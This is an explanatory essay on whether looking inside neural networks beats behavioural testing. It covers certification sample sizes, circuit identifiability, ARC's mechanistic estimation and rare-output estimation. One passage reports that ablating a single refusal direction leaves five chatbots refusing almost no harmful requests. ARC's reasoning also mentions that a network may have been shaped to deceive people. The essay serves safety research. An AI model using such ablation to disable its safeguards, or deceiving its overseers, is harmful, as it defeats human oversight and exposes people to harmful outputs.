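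He and colleagues measure this likeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ P′). This is the average evidence that one trial provides for P over P′ when the results really follow P. They define the distance from the real mechanism to its nearest rival as

D* = max min Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ ‖ P′ₐ)

Here a is a type of trial, such as setting a particular input and recording a particular unit, and wₐ is the share of trials of that type. Pₐ gives the probabilities of the results under the real mechanism, and P′ₐ gives them under a rival mechanism. The minimum is over all mechanisms that would make the claim false, and the maximum is over all ways of dividing up the trials. D* is therefore the evidence per trial, in the best available experiment, against the rival that is hardest to rule out.

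If D* is zero, more trials don't help, because any method that asserts false claims at most 5 per cent of the time will also assert this true claim at most 5 per cent of the time. If D* is above zero, a method that is certain to establish the claim eventually, with an error rate of at most α, needs at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average. He and colleagues also describe a method that comes close to this minimum when α is very small and doesn't require knowing the mechanism in advance.

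The 3/n limit is a simple case of this formula. Suppose the claim is that a network fails on less than a share p of inputs, and in fact it never fails. The nearest rival claim is that it fails on exactly that share. Each pass provides −ln(1 − p), or about p, of evidence against the rival. For α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is about 3, so the tester needs about 3/p tests.

Halving the gap between the true success rate and the claimed threshold roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. Suppose the claim is that an intervention succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time. Testing it requires at least about 293 trials if the true rate is 94 per cent, 1,260 if it is 92 per cent, and 5,230 if it is 91 per cent.

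### What one recording adds

He and colleagues constructed two small systems that show how D* can be zero. One has four units, each on or off. At every step, each unit turns on if an odd number of the other three were on. The units are noisy and follow this rule between 78 and 85 per cent of the time. The other is a chain. Its first unit is on or off at random, and each later unit copies the one before it correctly about 70 per cent of the time.

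A tester sets the first unit and reads one output two steps later. In both the four-unit network and the chain, the output matches the input 57.8 per cent of the time, whatever the state of the other units at the start. But signals in the network can return to the unit they came from, while signals in the chain only move forward. He and colleagues measured this difference with integrated information, φ, which is roughly how much of a system's influence on its own states disappears when someone cuts the system in the least damaging way. Their argument doesn't depend on the theory that identifies φ with consciousness. φ is 0.28 bits for the network and 0 for the chain. Because both systems give the same test result, no number of these tests can establish that the network's φ is above zero.

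A researcher can tell the two systems apart by recording one internal unit halfway through. If the sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the researcher can expect odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials, or after about 4 if all four units are recorded.

The example is limited, because a tester who could also read suitable outputs after one step or three would see a difference without any internal recording. But He and colleagues also proved that, for every network with feedback and any single delay, some larger network without feedback gives the same outputs at that delay.

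Internal recordings can fail in the same way. If a researcher never records one of the four units and reads the others only after a single step, the results may be compatible with values of φ from 0 to 1.13 bits. More trials of the same kind won't narrow that range, but recording the missing unit would, and reading the other three again at a later step can too.

A claim can also be true by a wide margin and still be hard to establish. Some small changes to a network make φ drop suddenly. He and colleagues studied networks closer and closer to such a drop, all with φ at least 0.389 bits above the threshold in the claim. The median number of trials needed rose from about 24,000 to 176 million, because a network just past the drop gives almost the same results, but the claim is false for it.

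*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026) describes a model with 30 million parameters that answers questions by following a chain of relations, as in "the teacher of the sister of Ann". The model took 13,055 rounds of training to learn chains of three relations in English-like sentences. During those rounds it never got more than 3 of 40 questions about chains of four right, and at the end it got none right. It then learned chains of four in only 8 rounds. It may have already developed most of what it needed, or it may have learned something new very quickly. The test scores fit both accounts, and recordings have not settled which is correct.

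Lam-Muir also trained a simple classifier to predict the correct answer from the model's activations on questions the model couldn't yet answer. The classifier was right 5.6 per cent of the time, against 4.8 per cent for a baseline that relied only on how common each answer was. For questions written in symbols, the figures were 10.2 and 4.6 per cent. So the activations contained a little information about the answer, but this doesn't show that the model used it. Lam-Muir concludes that researchers now need to intervene on the model.

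### Certifying circuits in language models

He and colleagues applied their theory to unfinished sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to". They compared GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, with five models of the same design. Those five shared a training recipe and differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made at the start of training and during it.

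For each sentence, the researchers prepared a second one in which the other name was repeated, so that the right answer was "Tom" instead of "Anna". They then replaced the outputs of a set of attention heads at the last token with those from the second sentence. The replacement succeeded if the model then gave "Tom" a higher probability than "Anna". They defined the circuit size as the smallest number of heads for which the replacement succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time. Using 2,048 pairs of sentences, they tested every combination of the 14 most influential heads, as well as each of the 144 heads alone and every pair of them.

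| Model | Accuracy on the task | Heads needed | Success rate of the best set of that size | Median trials to establish that this many heads are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 3 | 90.5% | 93,916 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 2 | 96.3% | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 2 | 90.7% | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 2 | 97.5% | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 2 | 90.5% | 72,728 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 2 | 95.6% | 656 |

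The models are almost equally accurate, so their scores on the task don't show that GPT-2 small needs an extra head. That difference is substantial, since its best pair of heads succeeds only 46.6 per cent of the time. Differences among the other five models depend more on the threshold. At a stricter threshold of 95 per cent success, seeds 49 and 343 need three heads and the other three still need two. In one of the five, the number of heads needed at this threshold rose from two to three and returned to two during the second half of training, while accuracy on the task stayed above 97 per cent.

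The table also shows how much the number of trials depends on the gap. Researchers often try each set of heads on a fixed batch of prompts and report the best result. With hundreds of candidate sets, luck will make some look better than they are. On batches of 100 prompts, this practice produced claims that were false by half a percentage point 38 per cent of the time. On batches of 2,000, it still did so 16 per cent of the time. The method of He and colleagues, which keeps collecting evidence until it reaches a fixed standard, produced no such claim in 3,600 attempts.

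The researchers then tried the method on seven newer models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were completing sentences with names, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. Before each final experiment, they recorded the claim they would test and the number of trials they expected it to need. They established 220 of 223 claims that some small set of heads was enough, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials for each. For 89 per cent of these claims, the number of trials fell within the predicted range. The three failures came from the smallest model, where the best sets succeeded about 98.1 per cent of the time and the claim required more than 98 per cent.

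A researcher can show that two heads are enough by finding one pair that works, but showing that at least three are needed requires ruling out every head on its own and every pair, which took between about 110,000 and 330,000 trials per model. The researchers established an exact circuit size in 6 of 16 combinations of model and task. Three models from the Qwen2.5 family all recall capitals with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy, but the one with 1.5 billion parameters needs exactly two heads, while the smaller and larger models each need exactly three.

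The same method worked for a claim about safety. Many chatbots refuse harmful requests, and earlier research had traced refusal to a single direction, or pattern, in a model's activations. In each of five models, He and colleagues used 120 to 200 trials to establish that removing one such direction leaves the model refusing less than 10 per cent of harmful requests. The models refused 65 to 91 per cent of these requests before the direction was removed and at most 1.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if a phrase such as "I cannot" appeared near its start, so the figures don't show how helpful the other responses were.

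The trial counts exclude the work of finding something to test. The 220 successful experiments on whether a small set of heads was enough took about 335,000 interventions in total, and the experiments that ruled out smaller sets took about 2.3 million. The earlier searches and pilot studies took about 8 million more. A tester could fairly ask to include that earlier work when comparing the effort of looking inside a network with the effort of testing it.

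These results also explain less than the Dallas experiments did. They confirm that certain heads carry enough information to change the answer, but they don't show how the heads compute it or whether a different set would work as well. Researchers who look inside a language model still can't try every prompt. The sentences about names came from 12 templates and 149 names, so, like the 3/n limit, the claims about them are supported only for the kind of input tested. Applying them to ordinary conversation would require testing them there.

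## Do internal findings single out one mechanism?

He and colleagues showed that a few attention heads were enough to change a model's answer, but they did not rule out that other sets of heads could do the same. A defender of testing can therefore argue that people who look for mechanisms face the same problem they see in testing. They object that different mechanisms can give the same outputs, but several mechanisms may also pass the limited number of experiments they rely on.

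A mechanism is identifiable if the available evidence singles it out from all its rivals. The most direct check is to list the rivals and test each one, which is practical only when the network is tiny.

### Listing the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this for networks that compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Their main example has two layers of three neurons each between the inputs and the output. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another is to check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and output 1 if either holds.

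The researchers first looked for circuits by trying every way of removing parts of the network, and found 85 that still gave the right answers. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, by choosing a threshold above which its activation counts as 1. A reading was valid if the gates and the neurons agreed at every step. Each circuit had about 536 valid readings on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

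They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that might carry out the intermediate steps. They applied Geiger and colleagues' interchange test to each match, and 159 matches passed for every pair of inputs, including some for each algorithm.

As layer size increased from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute up to four gates at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but adding gates beyond four made no clear difference.

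Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They made those layers only three neurons wide to be able to count the circuits, so this is limited evidence about ordinary large networks.

### How different are the rivals?

These counts exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit in another XOR network. Two of them differ only in the output neuron, which is "not P" in one and "Q and not P" in the other, where P and Q are neurons in the previous layer. The two gates give different results only when P and Q are both 0, which doesn't happen for any of the network's four possible inputs.

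Only six of the 24 readings remain if we count two as the same whenever they give every neuron the same value for all four inputs. Those six differ in where they draw the line between 0 and 1. One neuron, for example, has three activation levels. Its activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when only one input is 1, and lowest when both are 1. Each reading merges two of these levels, so the neuron detects that both inputs are 0 if the threshold is high, or that at least one input is 0 if it is low.

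Other rival explanations differ more seriously, because they involve different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. For this second network, the researchers tried all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain complexity. All 56 give the right outputs, so testing the network's outputs could not have ruled out any of them. Interchange experiments on its internals ruled out 52 and left four.

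### When any translation is allowed

Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that the interchange test becomes trivial if researchers may use any translation between a network's activations and an algorithm's steps, however complicated. Any algorithm that solves a task then counts as a causal abstraction of any network that solves it.

The proof also assumes that the inputs can be listed, as they can with text. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, and every layer must have some activations that lead to each possible output. The network also needs enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps. Sutter and colleagues think these conditions hold, at least approximately, for most networks people study.

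For example, suppose the network that adds three numbers starts with the last two, but a researcher claims that it starts with the first two. The input 2, 3 and 4 produces different activations from any other input, so a complicated translation can recover the three numbers from the activations and calculate 2 + 3 itself. The researcher then replaces this sum with 7, which should make the network output 7 + 4 = 11. The translation has to turn the result back into activations, and it can map it to ones that produce 11. The network then passes the test even though the translation, rather than the network, added the first two numbers.

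Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice by using a second neural network as the translation. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the task of completing sentences such as the one about Anna and Tom. The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names, then picks the one that should come next. They found that the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random. An untrained model can't do the task, so the translation must have supplied the algorithm.

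In a simpler experiment, the choice of translation also affected where a step seemed to take place. A small network had to detect when two pairs of items were either both equal or both unequal. With a linear translation, which can only rotate or reflect the list of activations, the proposed steps matched the early layers much better than the third layer. With the more flexible translation, they matched all the layers almost perfectly. Even an untrained network passed more than 80 per cent of the interchange tests.

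This result threatens the Dallas experiments less than it might seem. The researchers represented "Texas" and "California" as fixed patterns, and a translation that simple has little capacity to implement an algorithm itself. In the largest Pythia model, a linear translation came close to a perfect match only after training, and the match improved roughly as the model learned the task.

### The dead salmon

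In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to track the people's emotions. The analysis made so many comparisons that some looked significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from research on neural networks. Sparse autoencoders have found features that look meaningful in language models with random weights. Images meant to show which parts of an input affected a network's output can still look plausible after the network's weights are randomised.

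The paper also gives a new example, in which a language model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Many measurements of its activations were compared with whether each review was positive. Some were correlated at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, which about one comparison in 20 will reach by chance. A standard correction for the number of comparisons deals with this problem.

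Training a simple classifier on the activations raises a different problem. In the same example, the classifier predicted with some success whether a review was positive. This needn't be luck, since even a random network produces different activations for "wonderful" and "dreadful". The classifier can learn from these differences which words go with good reviews, even though the network has no mechanism for judging reviews.

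*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and checking whether the trained network gives a stronger result. This can take little computation. With 20 randomised copies, the probability that the trained network beats them all by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent.

The comparison can show that a finding depends on what the network learned, but it can't choose between two explanations of the trained network. For that, the paper proposes stating the problem as one of statistical estimation. Researchers specify a distribution μ of questions about the network N, a set of permitted explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is its average over the questions:

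L(e) = average of D(N's answer to q, e's answer to q), for questions q drawn from μ

The mechanism is identifiable for this purpose if only one permitted explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences the researchers have agreed to ignore. If several tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them, which for the second XOR network would mean all four formulas. This is more honest than picking one, but it may not be possible for a large model, where nobody can list the candidates.

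### Two studies of circuits in language models

Two papers from 2026 searched real language models for several circuits that do the same task, and reached nearly opposite conclusions. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete sentences by supplying a name. Each circuit was a subset of the roughly 32,500 connections between the model's components, and had to do the task with all the other connections set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

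Chen and colleagues found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both got every sentence right. The circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of the connections in either circuit. Across 20 searches, 7,382 connections appeared at least once, but only 11 appeared every time. They conclude that the model contains many distinct, competing mechanisms for the task, and that no circuit is *the* mechanism.

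The small overlap is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46 connections, and these two share twice as many despite the penalty. The 11 connections common to all 20 circuits are enough by themselves to get more than 90 per cent of sentences right, and three of them are enough to get 86.7 per cent right. These three form a path from the input to the first MLP, then to an attention head in a late layer, then to the output.

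Removing any one of the three connections from the full model hardly affects its accuracy, but removing any two reduces it to about 31 per cent. When the researchers excluded all three from the search, it found no circuit that got more than 80 per cent of sentences right. It did find good circuits without them when the researchers treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks. The three connections therefore look much like a common core for the task as a whole, although a circuit can handle either order alone without them.

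Another result casts doubt on whether the two circuits are independent mechanisms. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. The rest of the model still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. Either the 96 missing connections were essential to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when most of the model is switched off.

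A single mechanism can contain many circuits. Suppose ten attention heads each add 1 point to the score of the right name, and the wrong name starts 2.5 points ahead. Any three of the heads are then enough to give the right answer, so there are 120 three-head circuits, some of which have no heads in common. But the model always adds up all ten contributions, so it has only one mechanism. Chen and colleagues explain their results similarly, saying that the model's decision depends on a sum of many contributions and that many different selections of them have nearly the same sum.

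Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether different circuits also work differently. Jingcheng Niu co-wrote both papers. The task was to continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with D. They sorted tokens into four groups by frequency, then searched for a circuit using each group separately and a mixture of them. They did this three times for each of five Pythia models, finding 75 circuits in total.

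Circuits from different groups had different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger, but these differences did not show that the models copy rare words by a special method. Connections found for one group usually also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups gave at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. When the researchers swapped activations between runs with rare and common tokens, one could replace the other.

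A test that finds no difference is only informative if it would have found a real one. The researchers therefore trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or ignoring it and using memorised pairs. In six of these models, removing components confirmed that the rules relied on different parts, and the researchers' method detected the difference. It could still have missed very small differences, or differences between features inside a component.

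The two papers agree that a search for circuits doesn't return a unique answer. They disagree about what this implies, and the second paper has better evidence because it tested what the circuits do as well as which connections they contain. Chen and colleagues may still be right about sentences with names, since the two papers studied different tasks. To show this, they would need to find an intervention that affects two of their circuits differently.

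### Limiting the translation

A natural response to Sutter and colleagues' result is to allow only simple translations, such as linear ones. This prevents the worst abuses, but it assumes that networks represent information linearly, and there is evidence of exceptions. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the assumption because the linear results followed the model's own progress, but they admit they can't justify it formally. Their linear translations also sometimes did better at the task than the model, so even a linear translation may supply part of the procedure.

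A simple translation isn't enough to produce a unique explanation either. The readings of the XOR network used a single threshold for each neuron, which is about as simple as a translation can be, and thousands of them passed. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because several circuits may be equally small. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

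### Asking for new predictions

A better requirement is that an explanation predict the results of experiments that weren't used to find it. Sutter and colleagues fitted a flexible translation to sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with another set. A model that works by checking the order of the names should do so for new names too, so the failure is evidence against the translation.

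New interventions can also separate explanations that agree on every ordinary input. In the XOR network, a researcher could run an input that makes P 0 and Q 1, then replace Q's activation with one from an input that makes Q 0. "Not P" predicts an output of 1, and "Q and not P" predicts 0. Méloux and colleagues used interchange tests only when they started from an algorithm. Also using them to check their readings of circuits might have reduced the number of valid readings.

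Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, turn this into a general rule. Showing that a part matters doesn't show what it does, so researchers should state the operation they think it performs and look for an intervention for which rival accounts predict different results. One of their examples is a 2016 experiment on mice. Before a planned movement, neurons in both halves of a mouse's brain become active. Each half might maintain the plan alone, the two might each keep a copy, or each might depend on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but it didn't when they silenced both. The results suggest that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

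Silencing either half alone would have suggested that neither was important, just as removing one of GPT-2's three core connections does. The choice of experiments therefore matters more than their number. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, cites a similar result about models of real brains. Even a complete map of the connections is often not enough to determine the neurons' activity, but recordings from a few well-chosen neurons can be.

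Richer experiments can rule out rival explanations but can't add new ones. In GPT-2, for example, Chen and colleagues found that when a circuit only had to choose the right name, the two least similar circuits found by one method shared 6.4 per cent of their connections. The figure rose to 34 per cent when circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

### When two explanations count as one

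Some rival explanations will fit the results of every experiment, and researchers could decide to treat these as a single explanation. But it is hard to define when two explanations are the same without making the definition so loose that it hides real differences. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Under this definition, "not both inputs are 1" and "at least one input is 0" would be the same explanation in different words.

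Nobody can examine every possible implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate the answer from samples. They make variants of each of two models by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether a model's activations are more like those of its own variant or those of the other model. If f is the share of comparisons in which its own variant is closer, the score is

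1 − |2f − 1|

If the two models work the same way, the variant should be closer about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If they work differently, the variant should nearly always be closer, which gives a score near 0.

They tried this on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four algorithms sort the list and two look for duplicates. Each had 100 implementations, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Pairs of implementations scored high if they used the same algorithm, 0.43 on average if they used different sorting algorithms, and 0.01 if one sorted the list and the other looked for duplicates. The method can therefore recognise degrees of similarity between networks that do the same task almost equally well.

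They also compared language models on sentences with names. Earlier research had found that Pythia models of different sizes share one circuit and GPT-2 models share another. The average score was 0.73 within the first family, 0.92 within the second and 0.13 between them. These scores agree with the earlier findings but aren't fully independent of them, because Sun and Toneva used the published circuits to decide which parts they could safely change. The score also relies on linear comparisons of activations, so it depends on the assumption about how networks represent information.

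### Accepting several levels

Someone could instead accept that a network has several correct explanations. This is right when the explanations answer different questions. "The model copies an earlier sequence" and "these two heads match and copy tokens" are both true of the same behaviour, at different levels. Hu and colleagues suggest looking for the level at which an explanation stays the same when the details change, for example the level of an algorithm that models of different sizes share even though they use different heads to carry it out.

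That level may not exist, or may be hard to find. Dhawan searched 50 trained versions of a model of the fruit fly's visual system, all with the same wiring, for small sets of cell types that were enough to reproduce the model's normal responses to motion. Dhawan found such sets in only 25 versions. We may therefore learn little about one version from an explanation of another.

Appealing to different levels also can't reconcile explanations that contradict each other at the same level. A network that adds three numbers can't start by adding only the first two and also start by adding only the last two. Méloux and colleagues fixed the question and the kind of answer in advance, so differences of purpose or level couldn't account for the disagreement. They add that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. But someone who claims to know which steps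 the network takes does need one, though its wording can vary.

### Is this the tester's problem again?

The countercharge is right that internal evidence and test results can both fail to rule out rival explanations. In the theory of He and colleagues, a claim cannot be established if some rival gives the same results in every permitted experiment, whether those experiments are internal or behavioural. Internal evidence also has a source of doubt that testing lacks. A tester can read an output directly, but an activation has to be translated, and the translation may be wrong or may itself perform the computation credited to the network.

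A tester can't separate mechanisms whose outputs always match, but a researcher with the weights can run an experiment to decide between two explanations if they predict different results for some intervention. Explanations that predict the same result for every intervention may differ only in wording or in where they draw a boundary, as many of the XOR readings did.

Internal experiments therefore leave the same kind of uncertainty as testing, plus the problem of translation, but they can leave much less of it. In the second XOR network, testing left 56 formulas and the internal experiments left four. Nobody has a comparable count for a language model, where researchers can't list the rival explanations and may not think of the experiment that would separate them.

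## Does knowing the inside tell us more than testing at the same cost?

If internal experiments can rule out explanations that testing leaves open, someone who knows how a network works should be able to predict its behaviour better than a tester with the same amount of computing time. ARC uses this comparison as the standard for its own research.

This standard is hard to meet because random testing works very well. To estimate a network's average output, a tester runs it on N random inputs and averages the results. The expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. If each output is scored as right or wrong, 10,000 tests typically put the estimate within about half a percentage point of the truth, however complicated the network is.

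### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that an estimator given a short explanation of a network can always do at least as well as sampling in the same computing time.

To state this in symbols, let M be the network, θ its weights and π the explanation, which may be at most a fixed multiple of the length of θ. Let x be a random input and c a randomly chosen question about the network. For example, c could be the opening of a prompt, and x the rest. A tester who runs 1/ε² samples for each question has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance. The estimator, G, must take no longer than those samples, up to a constant factor, and must satisfy

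average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E[M(c, x)])² ≤ ε² × average over c of Var[M(c, x)]

where E and Var are the mean and variance over x. With ε = 0.01, the estimator has to compete with 10,000 samples.

The estimator must also be mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its answer from the network's structure. Sampling is inductive, because it assumes that untried inputs resemble the ones already tried. ARC illustrates the difference with a network that takes n binary digits as input. A crude analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. A tester would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the hundred 1s already seen and keeps the estimate of 0 for all other inputs. If n is 20, that is about 0.0001.

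The tester's answer is more likely to be right if the hundred inputs were random. ARC thinks that if the network always outputs 1, there must be a short explanation of why, and the estimator should give the right answer once it has that explanation. Sampling shows that there is a reason for the result without showing what it is.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) explains that a mechanistic estimator may choose at random which cases to examine, but may not assume that the other cases are similar. The post's reason is that training has shaped a network's weights to produce outputs that look good to people, and may have shaped them to deceive people. Nothing has shaped the weather or users' homework questions in that way, so ARC is willing to learn about a network's inputs from samples, but not about the network itself.

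### When structure helps and when it doesn't

The advantage of knowing a program's structure is clearest for rare events. Suppose that a program labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. A tester would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see one. ARC points out that someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million samples in total.

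The estimate is reliable only if the three conditions are independent. If the same inputs satisfy all three, the probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Testing three million samples would probably reveal an error that large, but it wouldn't reveal a weaker connection that raised the probability from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻¹². The reason for believing that the conditions are independent therefore has to come from the structure of the network.

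Some circuits have little structure that an estimator can use. Suppose that only ten of a circuit's binary inputs affect its output, and that the outputs for the 1,024 combinations of those ten are effectively random. An estimator that uses this information can check 512 combinations and assume that half of the rest give 1. Its estimate of how often the circuit outputs 1 is typically off by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for a tester with 512 random samples. This modest advantage is why ARC claims only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling in general. It expects them to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure.

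The principle also leaves out the large amount of time needed to find the explanation, because its limit covers only the time needed to use it. ARC therefore has another version of the conjecture, in which a second algorithm runs alongside the network's training and builds the explanation as it proceeds, in time proportional to the training time. If the two took equally long, building the explanation would double the total computing time. That might be worthwhile for a company that will run a model billions of times, but hardly for someone with one question about an existing model.

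Looking inside a network may tell us more than testing only if we also watch it train. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could learn more from its code, in a reasonable time, than from running it. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, looking inside would be no better than testing. The Alignment Research Center hopes to avoid this problem by recording each piece of structure as training adds it. Ordinary training isn't designed to scramble weights, so the problem is less pressing for a researcher who only wants to understand a typical network.

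### Outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024) compared several methods of estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight sources of random text, including hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and English words. For each source, they chose up to 256 tokens that the model would rank first for between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. They estimated the true probabilities by running the model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then allowed each method roughly 65,536 runs. In that many runs, ordinary sampling would almost never find an input for which the model ranked the chosen token first.

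Two of the methods used gradients to search for inputs that produced the token. Gradients measure how small changes to the input would affect the token's score. The methods then corrected for the search with importance sampling, which gives less weight to inputs that the search made more common. If the search made an input 1,000 times as common as usual, for example, a success on that input counted as a thousandth of a success.

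Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, worked without finding any such input. It recorded the model's last activations on 65,536 ordinary inputs and split each activation into two parts that were uncorrelated across the inputs. It then combined every first part with every second part to make about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and calculated how many would produce the token. The method is valid if the two parts are independent. A simpler method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score.

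Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the formula p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4 and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the formula penalises missing a danger more than raising a false alarm.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (equivalent to ordinary sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
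| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Search, changing each token independently | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search, allowing for interactions between tokens | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Lower scores are better, so searching for inputs did better at every size. This result doesn't clearly support either side of the dispute. The searches needed access to the weights to calculate gradients, but they used the gradients to choose better tests and didn't explain how the model computed its answer. Quadratic logit decomposition relied more on assumptions about the model's internals, and its main assumption was wrong. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, it improved but levelled off at a worse score than the searches. They attribute this to the two parts not being independent.

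They still think methods of this kind are worth developing, because a search can fail completely. For example, a model might output a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code designed so that nobody can find an input that gives a particular output. A search would find nothing, but someone who knew that the model computed a hash could treat the outputs as random and estimate the probability immediately.

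In July 2026, a second study of the same models and inputs made the searches look worse. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, objected that Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Wu and Hilton had needed the adjustment because the searches often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero, which would have made the score infinite. Parulekar and Liu designed a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

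They also proposed a new method that works on activations and breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. To estimate a probability of one in 100 million, it might go through eight stages. At each stage, it keeps the 10% of activations closest to producing the token, copies them, and changes the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a copy back below that stage's cutoff. Multiplying the eight factors of one tenth together gives the estimate.

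With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer one. Quadratic logit decomposition did better when underestimates carried much heavier penalties, because it tends to overestimate. The best method therefore depends on whether missed dangers or false alarms matter more. The new method also relies on an assumption about how activations are distributed, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates to that assumption.

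For these small models with one-token outputs and artificial inputs, methods that use the inside of the network clearly beat ordinary sampling on rare outputs, but none of these methods explains why a model produces the token.

### Deducing the average output of a random network

The best result for deduction so far concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons with random weights and normally distributed inputs. They estimated each network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs.

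A single neuron shows how this is possible. Suppose its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Calculus gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. A tester would need about 340,000 samples to estimate this average with a typical error of 0.001.

With many neurons and several layers, an exact calculation is infeasible, so the researchers track summary statistics of the activations, called cumulants. The first are the mean of each neuron's activation, how much each one varies, and how strongly pairs vary together. Further cumulants, involving three or four neurons at a time, measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, until it reaches the mean of the output.

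For a network with n neurons per layer, Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm reaches a squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach the same error, so deduction is faster by a factor of n. The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers whose neurons apply polynomial functions, and it requires n to be large and the permitted error to be small.

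Their experiments used the more common ReLU neurons. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, their best algorithms outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the algorithms did worse than sampling once they tracked terms involving four neurons.

Deduction did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the output of networks with four hidden layers to record whether a value exceeded a high threshold. Their algorithm estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 per cent, using as much computation as testing 5,695 samples. Testing that many samples would usually produce no such event.

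The researchers measured computation by counting arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that their programs often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised them for the hardware. The comparison also includes no computation for finding an explanation, because a random network's weights have no structure to explain beyond the randomness that the algorithm already assumes.

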